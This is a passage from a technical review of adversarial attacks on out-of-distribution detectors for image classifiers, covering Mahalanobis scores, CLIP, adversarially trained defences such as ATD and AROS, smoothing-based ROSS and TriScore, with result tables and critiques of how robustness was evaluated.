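### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues introduced the variant in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). The plain distance sums contributions from every direction in feature space. They found that, in a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images lay further out than CIFAR-100 images only along the 120 directions in which the training features varied most. The remaining directions added about the same amount for both groups, which obscured the difference.

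Their fix is to subtract a second distance that ignores the classes. With MDₖ(x) for the plain distance from the features h(x) to class k, the calculation is:

MD₀(x) = (h(x) − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (h(x) − μ₀)

s(x) = minₖ MDₖ(x) − MD₀(x)

Here μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of all the training features taken together. Along a direction in which the classes do not differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. The result also has a probabilistic reading. If pₖ is the Gaussian for class k and p₀ the Gaussian for all the data, then

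log pₖ − log p₀ = −½ (MDₖ − MD₀) + constant

so a low relative distance means that some class explains the image much better than the training data in general do.

On that CIFAR-100 network, the change raised AUROC from about 75% to 81%. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 94.42% with the plain score to 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. Anyone choosing by benchmark results would therefore have kept the plain score for the detector that Fort attacked.

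(Fort's formula for the plain score has a minus sign that is missing from his graphs. The scores quoted here follow the graphs, so higher still means less familiar.)

### Thirty steps on the detector's score

Fort enlarged 128 CIFAR-10 test images from 32×32 to 384×384 pixels, the size the network expects. He then ran a many-step gradient attack on the detector's score, moving every pixel value by η at each step:

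x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = x₍ₜ₎ − η · sign(∇s(x₍ₜ₎)), with η = 0.0003

He repeated this 30 times, so a pixel value that moved the same way every time would change by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.3/255. Fort's main results are for a change of 1/255, a single brightness level, and he got them by interpolating between the steps on either side. In one example, the plain Mahalanobis score of an aeroplane fell from about 2,800, typical of CIFAR-10 images, to about 600. A typical CIFAR-100 image scores about 1,000, so the altered aeroplane scored as more in-distribution than most of the images the detector was meant to accept. The method also worked in reverse, on a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab.

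The table shows AUROC for the altered CIFAR-10 images against the unaltered CIFAR-100 test set.

| Score | Before | After, at 1/255 | Altered images accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% | 24% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% | 89% |
| Softmax baseline | 94.28% | 27.48% | 71% |

An AUROC of 41.33% means that in most pairs of one altered CIFAR-10 image and one ordinary CIFAR-100 image, the detector ranks the unknown object as more familiar. It is not the percentage of altered images that the detector catches. Reversing the detector's ranking would not fix the problem, because the reversed version would score 58.67% on altered images and only 2.02% on unaltered ones.

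Fort gives no miss rates, but the AUROC implies a minimum, shown in the last column. If the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images and the detector flags a share f of the altered ones, each flagged image outscores at least 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the AUROC is at least 0.95f. The plain Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.4133, so f is at most 0.4133/0.95, or 43.5%. The detector therefore misses at least 56% of the altered images, and possibly many more.

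Less than four points separated the four scores before the attack, and more than 60 separated them afterwards. The plain Mahalanobis score lost its lead, and CLIP fell from third place to last. CLIP is a network from OpenAI that learned from 400 million captioned images to give a picture and a matching text similar feature vectors. Fort's CLIP detector compares an image with the names of the known and unknown classes:

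s(x) = maxⱼ sim(x, unknown name j) − maxᵢ sim(x, known name i)

Even the detector's score before the attack is inflated, because the detector receives the names of all ten unknown classes in advance. An opponent is unlikely to provide those names, and without them Fort and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only 69.49%.

Fort also tried house numbers from SVHN, a far-OOD set for CIFAR-100. The plain Mahalanobis score fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, starting higher and ending lower than on CIFAR-10. The relative score fell from 97.19% to 43.22%, losing most of the advantage it had on near data. Fort treats this as weak evidence that far-OOD detection may be easier to attack. At the least, the unfamiliar appearance of house numbers gave the detector no extra protection.

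### Ensembles and image size

Averaging the scores of two networks made the attack harder. Fort attacked the average score of ViT-L/16 and a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both of which take images of 224×224 pixels.

| Detector | Score | Before | After, at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Mahalanobis | 97.72% | 56.14% |
| Hybrid | Mahalanobis | 96.95% | 54.94% |
| Both | Mahalanobis | 97.91% | 68.67% |
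| ViT-L/16 | Relative | 96.92% | 69.82% |
| Hybrid | Relative | 97.09% | 68.53% |
| Both | Relative | 97.69% | 78.64% |

The best combination still loses 19.05 points (misprinted as 9.05 in the paper). On unaltered images, the ensemble beats its better member by less than one point with either score, so a benchmark would show almost none of the ensemble's benefit under attack.

ViT-L/16 with the plain score has an AUROC of 56.14% here, compared with 41.33% at 384×384 pixels. Fort showed that image size matters a great deal by attacking the original 32×32 pictures and letting the system enlarge them afterwards. AUROC then fell only to 93.11% for the plain score and 90.13% for the relative one. The enlarged picture has 442,368 colour values to change, 144 times as many as the original's 3,072.

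The most important qualification to the headline result is that the larger falls require access to the image after enlargement. An attacker who can submit only CIFAR-sized images, and change them by only one brightness level, does little damage. But many real cameras deliver large images, and an attacker could then alter every pixel. One brightness level is also a very small budget. Sehwag and colleagues had allowed eight and sixteen on images of the original size.

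### How much the numbers can bear

The main falls in AUROC are far too large to be chance, even though the sample is small. With 128 altered images, the standard error on an AUROC of 41% is at most about 4.4 points, and the AUROC fell by more than 56 points. The experiment on small images used only 32 of them, so its three-point gap between the plain and relative scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

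A bigger uncertainty is how effective the attack's search was. Fort calls his step size arbitrary, and he recorded the score when the changes reached 1/255 instead of looking for the most damaging change within that limit. A better search could lower the AUROCs further, so each AUROC measured after the attack is an upper bound on the detector's robustness. The relative Mahalanobis score may be harder to manipulate, perhaps because a change that brings an image closer to one class often brings it closer to the training data as a whole, and the subtraction then cancels part of the gain. Alternatively, its gradient may be harder to follow with this step size. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so 71.84% is not a reliable level of protection.

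Fort also had full access to the network, which a real attacker may lack.

### Later tests of foundation models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) of the Air Force Research Laboratory examined how much that access matters. Foundation models are large general-purpose networks, such as CLIP, that other developers download and reuse. Most developers use the same few, so an attacker has a good chance of guessing which one a system uses, or can prepare the attack on a similar one.

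The 2022 attack targeted CLIP with maximum concept matching, a version of the softmax baseline that uses text descriptions as the classes. The attack started from images of random noise and took 500 steps to bring each image's features close to those of a phrase naming one known class. The attacker needed that class name but no training data. On the same model used to make the images, the detector's AUROC was 0.2% with pet breeds as the known classes and 0% with 20 ImageNet classes.

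On a different CLIP model, the detector's AUROC was 79.6% for the pets and 71.6% for the ImageNet classes. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of the altered noise, respectively. A detector can therefore have an AUROC near 80% and still accept most of the attack images. Changes computed on CLIP also carried over to DINOv2, a foundation model trained on images without captions, and made a detector built on it reject 79.2% of altered pet photographs. Inkawhich and colleagues left attacks that start from unfamiliar natural photographs to later work, so their experiment does not repeat Fort's near-OOD test.

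Research on these models has continued, much of it without adversarial attacks. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 is a leading detector even without fine-tuning, and that CLIP fails on some tasks with closely related classes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) rank methods based on the Mahalanobis score among the most effective for ImageNet, and improve them on a set of 44 models by scaling each feature vector to length 1.

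*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP-style detectors are robust to ordinary image noise but very sensitive to the wording of the class descriptions. The first finding is consistent with Fort's, because random noise pushes the score in no particular direction, whereas an attack changes every pixel to move the score the way the attacker wants. Inkawhich and colleagues found the same contrast on CLIP. Random noise of up to 16/255 had very little effect, while optimised changes of half that size did severe damage.

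In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) propose defending CLIP by altering each incoming image again, using the model's own image encoder to push the features away from where the attacker left them. A follow-up, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), argues that this counterattack has a different objective from the original attack, and still describes better defence as an open challenge. Both papers aim to protect CLIP's labels, so the OOD score remains a separate target for attack.

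Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still find post-hoc detectors in general highly susceptible to attack. Their own detector, ROSS, takes the median score over many noisy copies of each image, then adds a bonus if the image already looks familiar and its scores barely vary. They report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. They attribute part of this to ROSS computing its score without gradients, but an attacker could still estimate a useful direction by averaging gradients over many noisy copies. Transformers also remain vulnerable, as Gursoy and Mansard report that an attack that also forced a wrong label evaded their detector on 86.5% of inputs with ViT-B/16 and 99.3% with Swin-T.

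## Defended detectors tested again with end-to-end attacks

Fort attacked undefended detectors. By 2022, other researchers had built detectors meant to withstand attacks and had reported good results. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested three of these detectors, ALOE, ATOM and OSAD. They used end-to-end attacks, which alter an image to move the detector's own score, and allowed changes of up to 8/255. When they attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, all three detectors did much worse than chance.

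### How the defences work

The standard way to protect a classifier is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack alters the training images, and the network learns to give the altered versions their correct labels. If J(x, y) is the classifier's error on an image x with label y, training looks for weights that minimise the average of

max J(x + δ, y), taking the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

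This makes the labels of familiar images harder to change, but the network never sees an unfamiliar image during training. An attacker may still be able to raise its confidence on a house number until the detector accepts it. ALOE therefore trains on attacked outliers as well. It adds a second average, over outliers x′ from another dataset:

λ · max J(x′ + δ, u)

The target u gives every class the same probability, so the network learns to assign equal probabilities to the classes for an outlier, even when an attack pushes it towards one class. The number λ sets how much weight the outliers get.

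ATOM also trains on outliers, but it protects only against changes to OOD images. OSAD trains without outliers. Its network has extra layers that filter out noise, and it learns to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one. This is meant to make it rely more on what the picture shows and less on fine pixel patterns.

### Three lenient tests

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the earlier good results to lenient testing. They report that ALOE's developers used a budget of only 1/255 for CIFAR-10. A detector that survives that attack may still fail at 8/255, even though people can't see a change of that size in CIFAR-10 images. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, the AUROC of an adversarially trained classifier with the Mahalanobis score fell from 47.3% at a budget of 4/255 to 23.2% at 8/255.

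ATOM's developers did not attack the ID images. Testing this way can hide the weakness of a defence that protects one kind of image at the expense of the other. If a network loses confidence very easily, an attacker will struggle to get an outlier accepted, but a tiny change to an ordinary image will get it rejected. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ATOM's AUROC was 72.8% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the OOD images and 8.9% when they attacked the ID images. Their own defence scored 73.9% under the OOD attack.

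OSAD's developers attacked the classifier and then measured how well the detector still worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared this with an attack on the detector, altering CIFAR-10 images in both cases:

| Target of the attack | OSAD's detection AUROC | OSAD's label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 81.3% | 41.9% |
| Detector | 54.4% | 77.7% |

Without any attack, OSAD's AUROC was 82.7%, so the attack on the classifier lowered it by less than two points while making most of the labels wrong. An attack can change a label from "cat" to "dog" without making the image look unfamiliar. The attack on the detector reduced detection far more and caused far fewer labeling errors, so testing with one attack cannot replace testing with the other.

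### Four ways to attack the same test

The re-test used the same kind of many-step attack as Fort's, making ID images look less familiar and OOD images more familiar.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed each AUROC with no attack, with only the ID images attacked, with only the OOD images attacked, and with both attacked. They averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For networks tested with several scores, it shows the score that did best when both sets of images were attacked, except for the vision transformer, where it shows the Mahalanobis score.

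| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The undefended vision transformer is the best detector in the table on unattacked images. When both the known and unknown images are attacked, its AUROC rounds to 0.000, which means it scored the unknown image as less familiar than the known one in fewer than 1 in 2,000 pairs.

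Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a defence for ordinary classifiers, designed to lose less accuracy than plain adversarial training. It was not made for OOD detection and is trained without outliers, yet it beats both ALOE and OSAD when the attack perturbs both in-distribution and OOD inputs. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence.

The results in the last column are severe because the effects of the two attacks add up. In the toy example from the first section, lowering every OOD score by 4.5 cut the AUROC from 88% to 44%. Raising every ID score by 4.5 instead has the same effect. Doing both puts 24 of the 25 pairs in the wrong order and ties the other, which gives an AUROC of 2%.

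Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the double attack effectively doubles the budget, and in an appendix they say that attacking one side at a time is more reasonable in practice. Their main finding, that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing, comes from the double attack. Under the single attacks, ALOE, OSAD and HAT all stay above 50%, though their performance is still poor. ALOE and OSAD are only a few points better than random guessing in the OOD column, which is the relevant one if the concern is strange objects getting through.

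The attack used 100 gradient steps on ATD and ATOM and ten on the other detectors, so the comparison does not favour ATD by giving it a weaker attack. In tests of how many steps were needed, the performance of HAT and OSAD stopped falling after about ten steps, and that of ATD after about 50.

### How ATD works

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) generates some of its own training outliers. The rationale is that a detector should train on more kinds of outliers than any one extra dataset can provide.

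1. Take a classifier already trained with HAT and remove its last layer. What remains turns an image x into a feature vector f(x) that small changes to the image do not move very far.
2. Train a generator G, a network that turns random noise z into fake feature vectors G(z). It tries to make them pass for the features of real ID images.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator D, to tell ID features from everything else. It sees attacked ID images, attacked real outliers (photographs of food) and the generator's fakes.
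4. Discard the generator. For a new image, a low D(f(x)) indicates an unfamiliar input.

The discriminator tries to maximise the sum of three averages, while the generator tries to make the last one small:

log min D(f(x + δ)) + α · log(1 − max D(f(x′ + δ))) + (1 − α) · log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is an ID image, x′ is a real outlier, and α is 0.5. The minimum and maximum correspond to the strongest attacks within the budget. Training approximates them with a many-step attack.

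The generator produces feature vectors instead of images because they have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack these fake features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. They found that attacking the fake features as well made training less effective.

Most of ATD's protection seems to depend on the features from the first step, since a detector can hardly be more stable than the features it uses. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the HAT network with an ordinary one, the AUROC under the double attack fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. When they kept the HAT features but trained the discriminator without attacks, it was 51.1%.

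With CIFAR-100 as the known data, ATD scored 87.7% without an attack and 55.3% when both known and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. The score under attack is barely above chance, but no earlier defence in the comparison scored above 36.3%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also checked ATD for gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradient no longer points towards damaging changes, even though those changes exist. One check is to prepare altered images on other networks and test the defended network on them. If those images did more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack must have missed damaging changes. Against ATD they did much less, leaving the AUROC at 86.5% or above. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lowered the double-attack figure for CIFAR-10 only slightly, to 68.8%. However, *RODEO* (2025), which introduced a later defence of the same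 name, points out that part of AutoAttack needs at least three outputs, so AutoAttack cannot run in full against a detector that produces a single score.

### The same defence on near images

An average over eight datasets can hide differences between them. The eight are handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet, three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN), birds, flowers, and COIL-100, which shows household objects on a plain background. Most of them look quite different from CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD set for CIFAR-10, but left it out of the average and reported it in an appendix. The next table compares ATD with HAT on some of the sets, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and a budget of 8/255.

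| Unfamiliar images | HAT, no attack | HAT, both attacked | ATD, no attack | ATD, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 88.8% | 44.1% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 75.0% | 45.2% | 98.8% | 90.2% |
| Places365 | 84.7% | 43.8% | 92.5% | 60.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.1% | 40.6% | 88.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 36.8% | 82.0% | 38.0% |

ATD is a large improvement on flowers and digits but almost none on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results are similar when only one set of images is attacked. ATD scores 58.0% and HAT 57.9% when only the ID images are attacked, and ATD scores 64.1% and HAT 60.6% when only the OOD images are attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues write that ATD is more robust than the other methods on every OOD dataset. This is true against HAT on CIFAR-100, but the margin is as small as 0.1 points.

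The harder pairing, with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, is worse still. ATD scores 57.5% before any attack and 13.8% after the double one.

A likely explanation is that few of the food photographs or generated features closely resemble CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues make a similar criticism of ALOE, which they say works only when its training outliers closely resemble the ones it is later given. The generator was supposed to solve this by imitating ID features, but the results suggest that its imitations were not close enough.

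Another problem with the bird dataset is that "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so a photograph of a bird is not OOD under OpenOOD's rule. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat the dataset as near-OOD because of this similarity. ATD separates it from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93.6%, so it must be responding to how the photographs look, or perhaps to which species they show. In either case, flagging the birds raises ATD's average score even though the classifier has a label for them.

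### A defence that holds on near images

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, noticed the same problem with averages. They explain that the benchmarks for ATD and *RODEO* combined several datasets, including handwritten digits, which raised the reported robustness. They instead tested the two CIFAR datasets directly against each other, attacking both at 8/255 with 1,000 steps and ten random starting points.

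| Detector | CIFAR-10 known: no attack / attacked | CIFAR-100 known: no attack / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 2.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% / 16.1% | 43.6% / 1.3% |
| ATD | 82.0% / 37.1% | 57.5% / 12.1% |
| *RODEO* | 75.6% / 37.8% | 61.5% / 29.0% |
| AROS | 88.2% / 80.1% | 74.3% / 67.0% |

ATD's figures are close to those in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' appendix, despite ten times as many attack steps. *RODEO* has the same weakness as ATD. Its AUROC under attack is 85.1% when the unknown images are LSUN scenes, but only 37.8% when they come from CIFAR-100.

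AROS is Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector, and its results are far better. It also begins with an adversarially trained classifier. To create fake outliers, it fits a Gaussian cloud to the features of each class and draws points from the unlikely outer parts of the cloud, so the fakes lie near the known data by design. It then passes the features z through a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), a layer that treats them as a point moving over time according to a learned rule:

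dz/dt = h(z)

A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, so that a point there doesn't move. It is stable if points that start close to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Near an equilibrium, h is approximately linear, and nearby points return if every eigenvalue of its matrix of derivatives has a negative real part. AROS adds terms to its training loss that push the matrix towards this condition. Familiar images and fake outliers should then settle at different equilibria, and a small change to an image should fade as its features move. A final layer keeps the two groups apart and gives the probability that the image is OOD.

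Mirzaei and Mathis tested which parts of their detector matter, using CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Replacing the stability loss with an ordinary classification loss reduced the AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%. When they kept the stability loss but used features from a network with no adversarial training, the AUROC under attack was still 56.7%. This is surprising because ATD's performance collapsed without robust features.

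Either stability works this well, or the ODE layer only makes the damaging changes harder for the attack to find. A layer that pulls many nearby points to the same place can also shrink or distort the gradient an attacker needs. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced SODEF, the classifier defence whose approach AROS adopts, and raised gradient masking as a possible explanation for some of its own results with ODEs.

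Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested SODEF's robustness on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its developers had reported 57.76% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.69% for the same network without the ODE. Their evaluation included images made by attacking the plain network with AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails. The plain network was robust enough that most of these images were unaltered.

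Croce and colleagues instead perturbed every image to make the plain network as wrong as possible, then tested SODEF on the resulting images. SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the plain network under AutoAttack. That gap is small for a sample of 1,000 images, but SODEF no longer showed the claimed improvement.

This test concerned labels and does not prove that AROS fails. But Mirzaei and Mathis also ran SODEF as a detector, and there the apparent benefit was much larger. Under the double attack with CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, SODEF scored 65.3%, while an adversarially trained classifier with the same kind of score reached 27.8%. If the layer adds no measurable protection for labels, a gain of 37.5 points in detection is suspect. AROS's scores also show little of the usual gap between near and far images. For CIFAR-10, its scores under attack range only from 80.1% on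 CIFAR-100 to 86.4% on house numbers. Good protection could produce this pattern, but so could an attack that gets stuck in the same way on every dataset. A convincing test would prepare strong attacks on the network without its ODE layer, as Croce and colleagues did, and aim them at the OOD score.

### Attacks that miss the detector

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* has the same problem that Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in OSAD's tests. Its detector, SaGD, maps each image into a spherical space and a hyperbolic space. Its training is adversarial and selects weights that can change slightly without increasing the error much. The OOD score is the nearest-neighbour distance.

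With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SaGD's average AUROC over six OOD sets falls only from 95.77% without an attack to 94.70% under PGD at 8/255, while ATD's falls from 94.15% to 79.63%. But the attacks come from a general toolbox for attacking classifiers, and they probably target the predicted label rather than the OOD score.

The results for CIFAR-100 support this reading. PGD raises SaGD's AUROC from 87.26% to 88.13%. FAB, another of the attacks, leaves ATD's AUROC at exactly 82.90%, its value without an attack. An attack on the detector's score should not improve detection, and it would be strange for one to have no effect at all. SaGD may still be robust, but these results can't establish it. The additional tests labelled "adaptive" can't either, because their attacks adjust their own settings, such as the step size, and are not designed for SaGD.

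The same paper also shows that adversarial training on one attack can fail to protect against another. SaGD normally trains on an attack called Jitter. A version trained on FGSM, the one-step attack, scored 91.20% against FGSM but 51.10% against FAB. It scored only 52.23% without an attack, so the training had damaged ordinary detection too.

Of the six OOD sets, OpenOOD counts only Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for CIFAR. OpenOOD dropped another of the six, the resized version of LSUN, because of its visible artefacts.

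### Smoothing in place of retraining

Adversarial training is expensive. ROSS, the 2026 post-hoc detector from Stoica and colleagues, avoids retraining. It makes 25 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each one, and runs an ordinary detector on all of them. From the 25 scores it takes the median m and the median absolute deviation d, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. In ROSS's formula, a higher score means a more familiar image:

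S = min(m, c) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/d)

The constant c is the value that 95% of ID images exceed, and λ is 0.05. If the median is below c, the score is the median. If it is above c, the image also gets a bonus, which is larger when the 25 scores agree closely. The bonus requires a median above c because some far-OOD images get very steady but low scores, and a bonus for steadiness alone would make them look like ID images.

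The main experiments use GEN, the entropy-based score, as the base detector. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, ROSS averages 84.72% AUROC on unaltered images. Its scores on the near sets, 84.09% for CIFAR-100 and 86.53% for Tiny ImageNet, fall within the range for the far sets, which runs from 78.80% for house numbers to 89.05% for Places365.

Stoica and colleagues report results under attack only as averages over the near and far sets together. They attack either the ID or the OOD images, but not both at once, so their figures should be compared with ATD's single-attack columns, although the OOD sets differ. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PRO, a rival method from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), searches around each image for the change that makes it look least familiar and uses the score found there, assuming that the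 scores of ID images fall less than those of OOD images.

| Detector | ID attacked | OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 26.04% | 3.51% |
| PRO with GEN | 55.99% | 10.54% |
| ROSS with GEN | 56.85% | 54.32% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.10% | 58.81% |

PRO makes every image look less familiar, which does little to stop an attacker who is making outliers look more familiar. A tester who attacked only the ID images would have missed this weakness and rated PRO and ROSS as equals. ODIN makes images look more familiar, and it is weaker against attacks on the ID images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a budget of 4/255, it scores 27.76% when the ID images are attacked and 31.36% when the OOD images are. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) ROSS doesn't shift images in either direction and is about equally strong against both attacks.

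ROSS is equally strong on both sides, but its scores are low. Across the four base detectors, it scores between 51% and 59% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and between 37% and 45% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. The noise also lowers its scores on unaltered images. With a quarter as much noise, ROSS reaches 91.15% on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests but only 18.94% when the OOD images are attacked at 8/255.

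Even these figures may be too high, because the attacks in the main tables follow the gradient of the base detector and ignore the median and the bonus. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues attack ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise, a method called expectation over transformation. They tried this on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with five noisy copies instead of the usual 25. The attack was weaker than the one on the base detector, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They argue that the base detector gives a more precise gradient, and that averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger than theirs.

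That may be right about the particular attack they ran. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can always start with the changes that work on the base detector and try to improve on them, so a good attack on the whole system should do at least as much damage. One that does less is probably weak. Five noisy copies give only a rough estimate of the gradient, and an attacker could average over many more. Stoica and colleagues add that attacks without access to gradients could not reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255, but they give no figures.

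They describe ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and suggest that stronger attacks may call for adversarially trained detectors such as ALOE or ATOM. That is poor advice for ATOM in particular, because its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.6% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the ID images.

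## TriScore under fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of Stoica and colleagues' attacks on ROSS targeted its base detector, so it remained unclear how ROSS would do against an attacker who targets the whole system. Gursoy and Mansard tested one detector, TriScore, against both kinds of attack. Against a fixed set of attacks on the classifier, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other post-hoc detectors. When the attack also took TriScore's score into account, 86% to 99% of the altered images got a wrong label and passed undetected.

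### Three signals and a gate

TriScore computes three signals from one classifier, on the theory that an attack which hides one warning sign will often leave another visible.

The first is a version of the energy score. Some classes tend to get higher logits than others whatever the photograph shows, so TriScore subtracts each class's average logit mᵢ before computing the energy:

e(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) − mᵢ)

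The second signal, boundary fragility, estimates how little the features would have to change for the predicted class to lose its lead. The lead, Δ(x), is the largest logit minus the average of the next four, and g(x) is the gradient of that lead with respect to features late in the network:

b(x) = −log(Δ(x)² / ‖g(x)‖²)

If a lead of 6 shrinks by 2 for each unit the features move, the features must move 3 units to erase it. If the lead shrinks by 12 per unit, half a unit is enough, so the image gets a higher fragility score. TriScore averages this score over the photograph, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy.

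The third signal uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the softmax probabilities for the original photograph differ from those for the mirrored and cropped copies. Mirroring or slightly cropping a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so a large difference suggests an unstable prediction.

TriScore rescales each signal so that ID images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines the rescaled signals zⱼ in a weighted average whose weights depend on the image:

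s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(max(0, zⱼ − κⱼ) / 0.6)

The cut-off κⱼ is the 90th percentile of the signal on ID images for energy, and the 70th percentile for the other two signals. Suppose the cut-offs are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and an image has signals of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3. Only the second signal exceeds its cut-off, so it gets 86% of the weight. The final score is about 1.75, compared with 0.83 for a plain average. Gursoy and Mansard set the averages and cut-offs using at most 5,000 ID images and no OOD or attacked images.

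### Ten attacks on the classifier

The fixed test used ten published attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a patch attack, all designed to change the classifier's label. The attacks that limit the change to each pixel used a limit of 4/255. The test extends OpenOOD's attack-data interface, so altered ImageNet photographs count as OOD and unaltered ones as ID. The AUROCs below are averages over the ten attacks. The last column gives results for all the attacks pooled, with a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered photographs.

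| Network | TriScore, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | Altered images TriScore flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.11% | 60.39% (PRO) | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 72.04% | 71.09% (PRO) | 10.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.11% | 61.99% (GEN) | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 65.91% | 65.43% (GEN) | 6.8% |

TriScore ranks first on all four networks. Even its narrowest lead, over GEN on Swin-T, is probably real, since resampling the images gave a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.82 points. But every detector did poorly. On the two transformers, TriScore caught less than 7% of the altered photographs at this threshold, while flagging photographs at random would catch 5%. To catch 95% of them, TriScore would have to flag between 71% and 89% of ordinary photographs, depending on the network.

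Much of the gain seems to come simply from combining detectors. Gursoy and Mansard also combined GEN, nearest neighbours and the softmax baseline by rank, and that trio averaged 66.8% across the four networks, compared with 65.8% for TriScore. Unlike TriScore, the trio needs a stored bank of 1.28 million training features. On ResNet-50, the fragility signal alone did better than the full TriScore combination. On unaltered OOD images, TriScore's average AUROC is 82.67%, and seven of the 15 baselines have a higher average.

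### Attacking the label and the score together

For the adaptive test, Gursoy and Mansard gave the attacker full access to TriScore and its settings. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each network, again within 4/255. The attack was optimized for both a wrong label and a low TriScore score, with λ setting the weight on the low score. They measured the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected at the threshold that gives 5% false alarms. The last column below, calculated from their sample sizes, shows how many of the photographs each network mislabelled before any attack.

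| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Mislabelled before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

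Swin-T looks like the safest of the four networks when the attack ignores TriScore (λ = 0), but it is the least safe when the attack takes TriScore into account.

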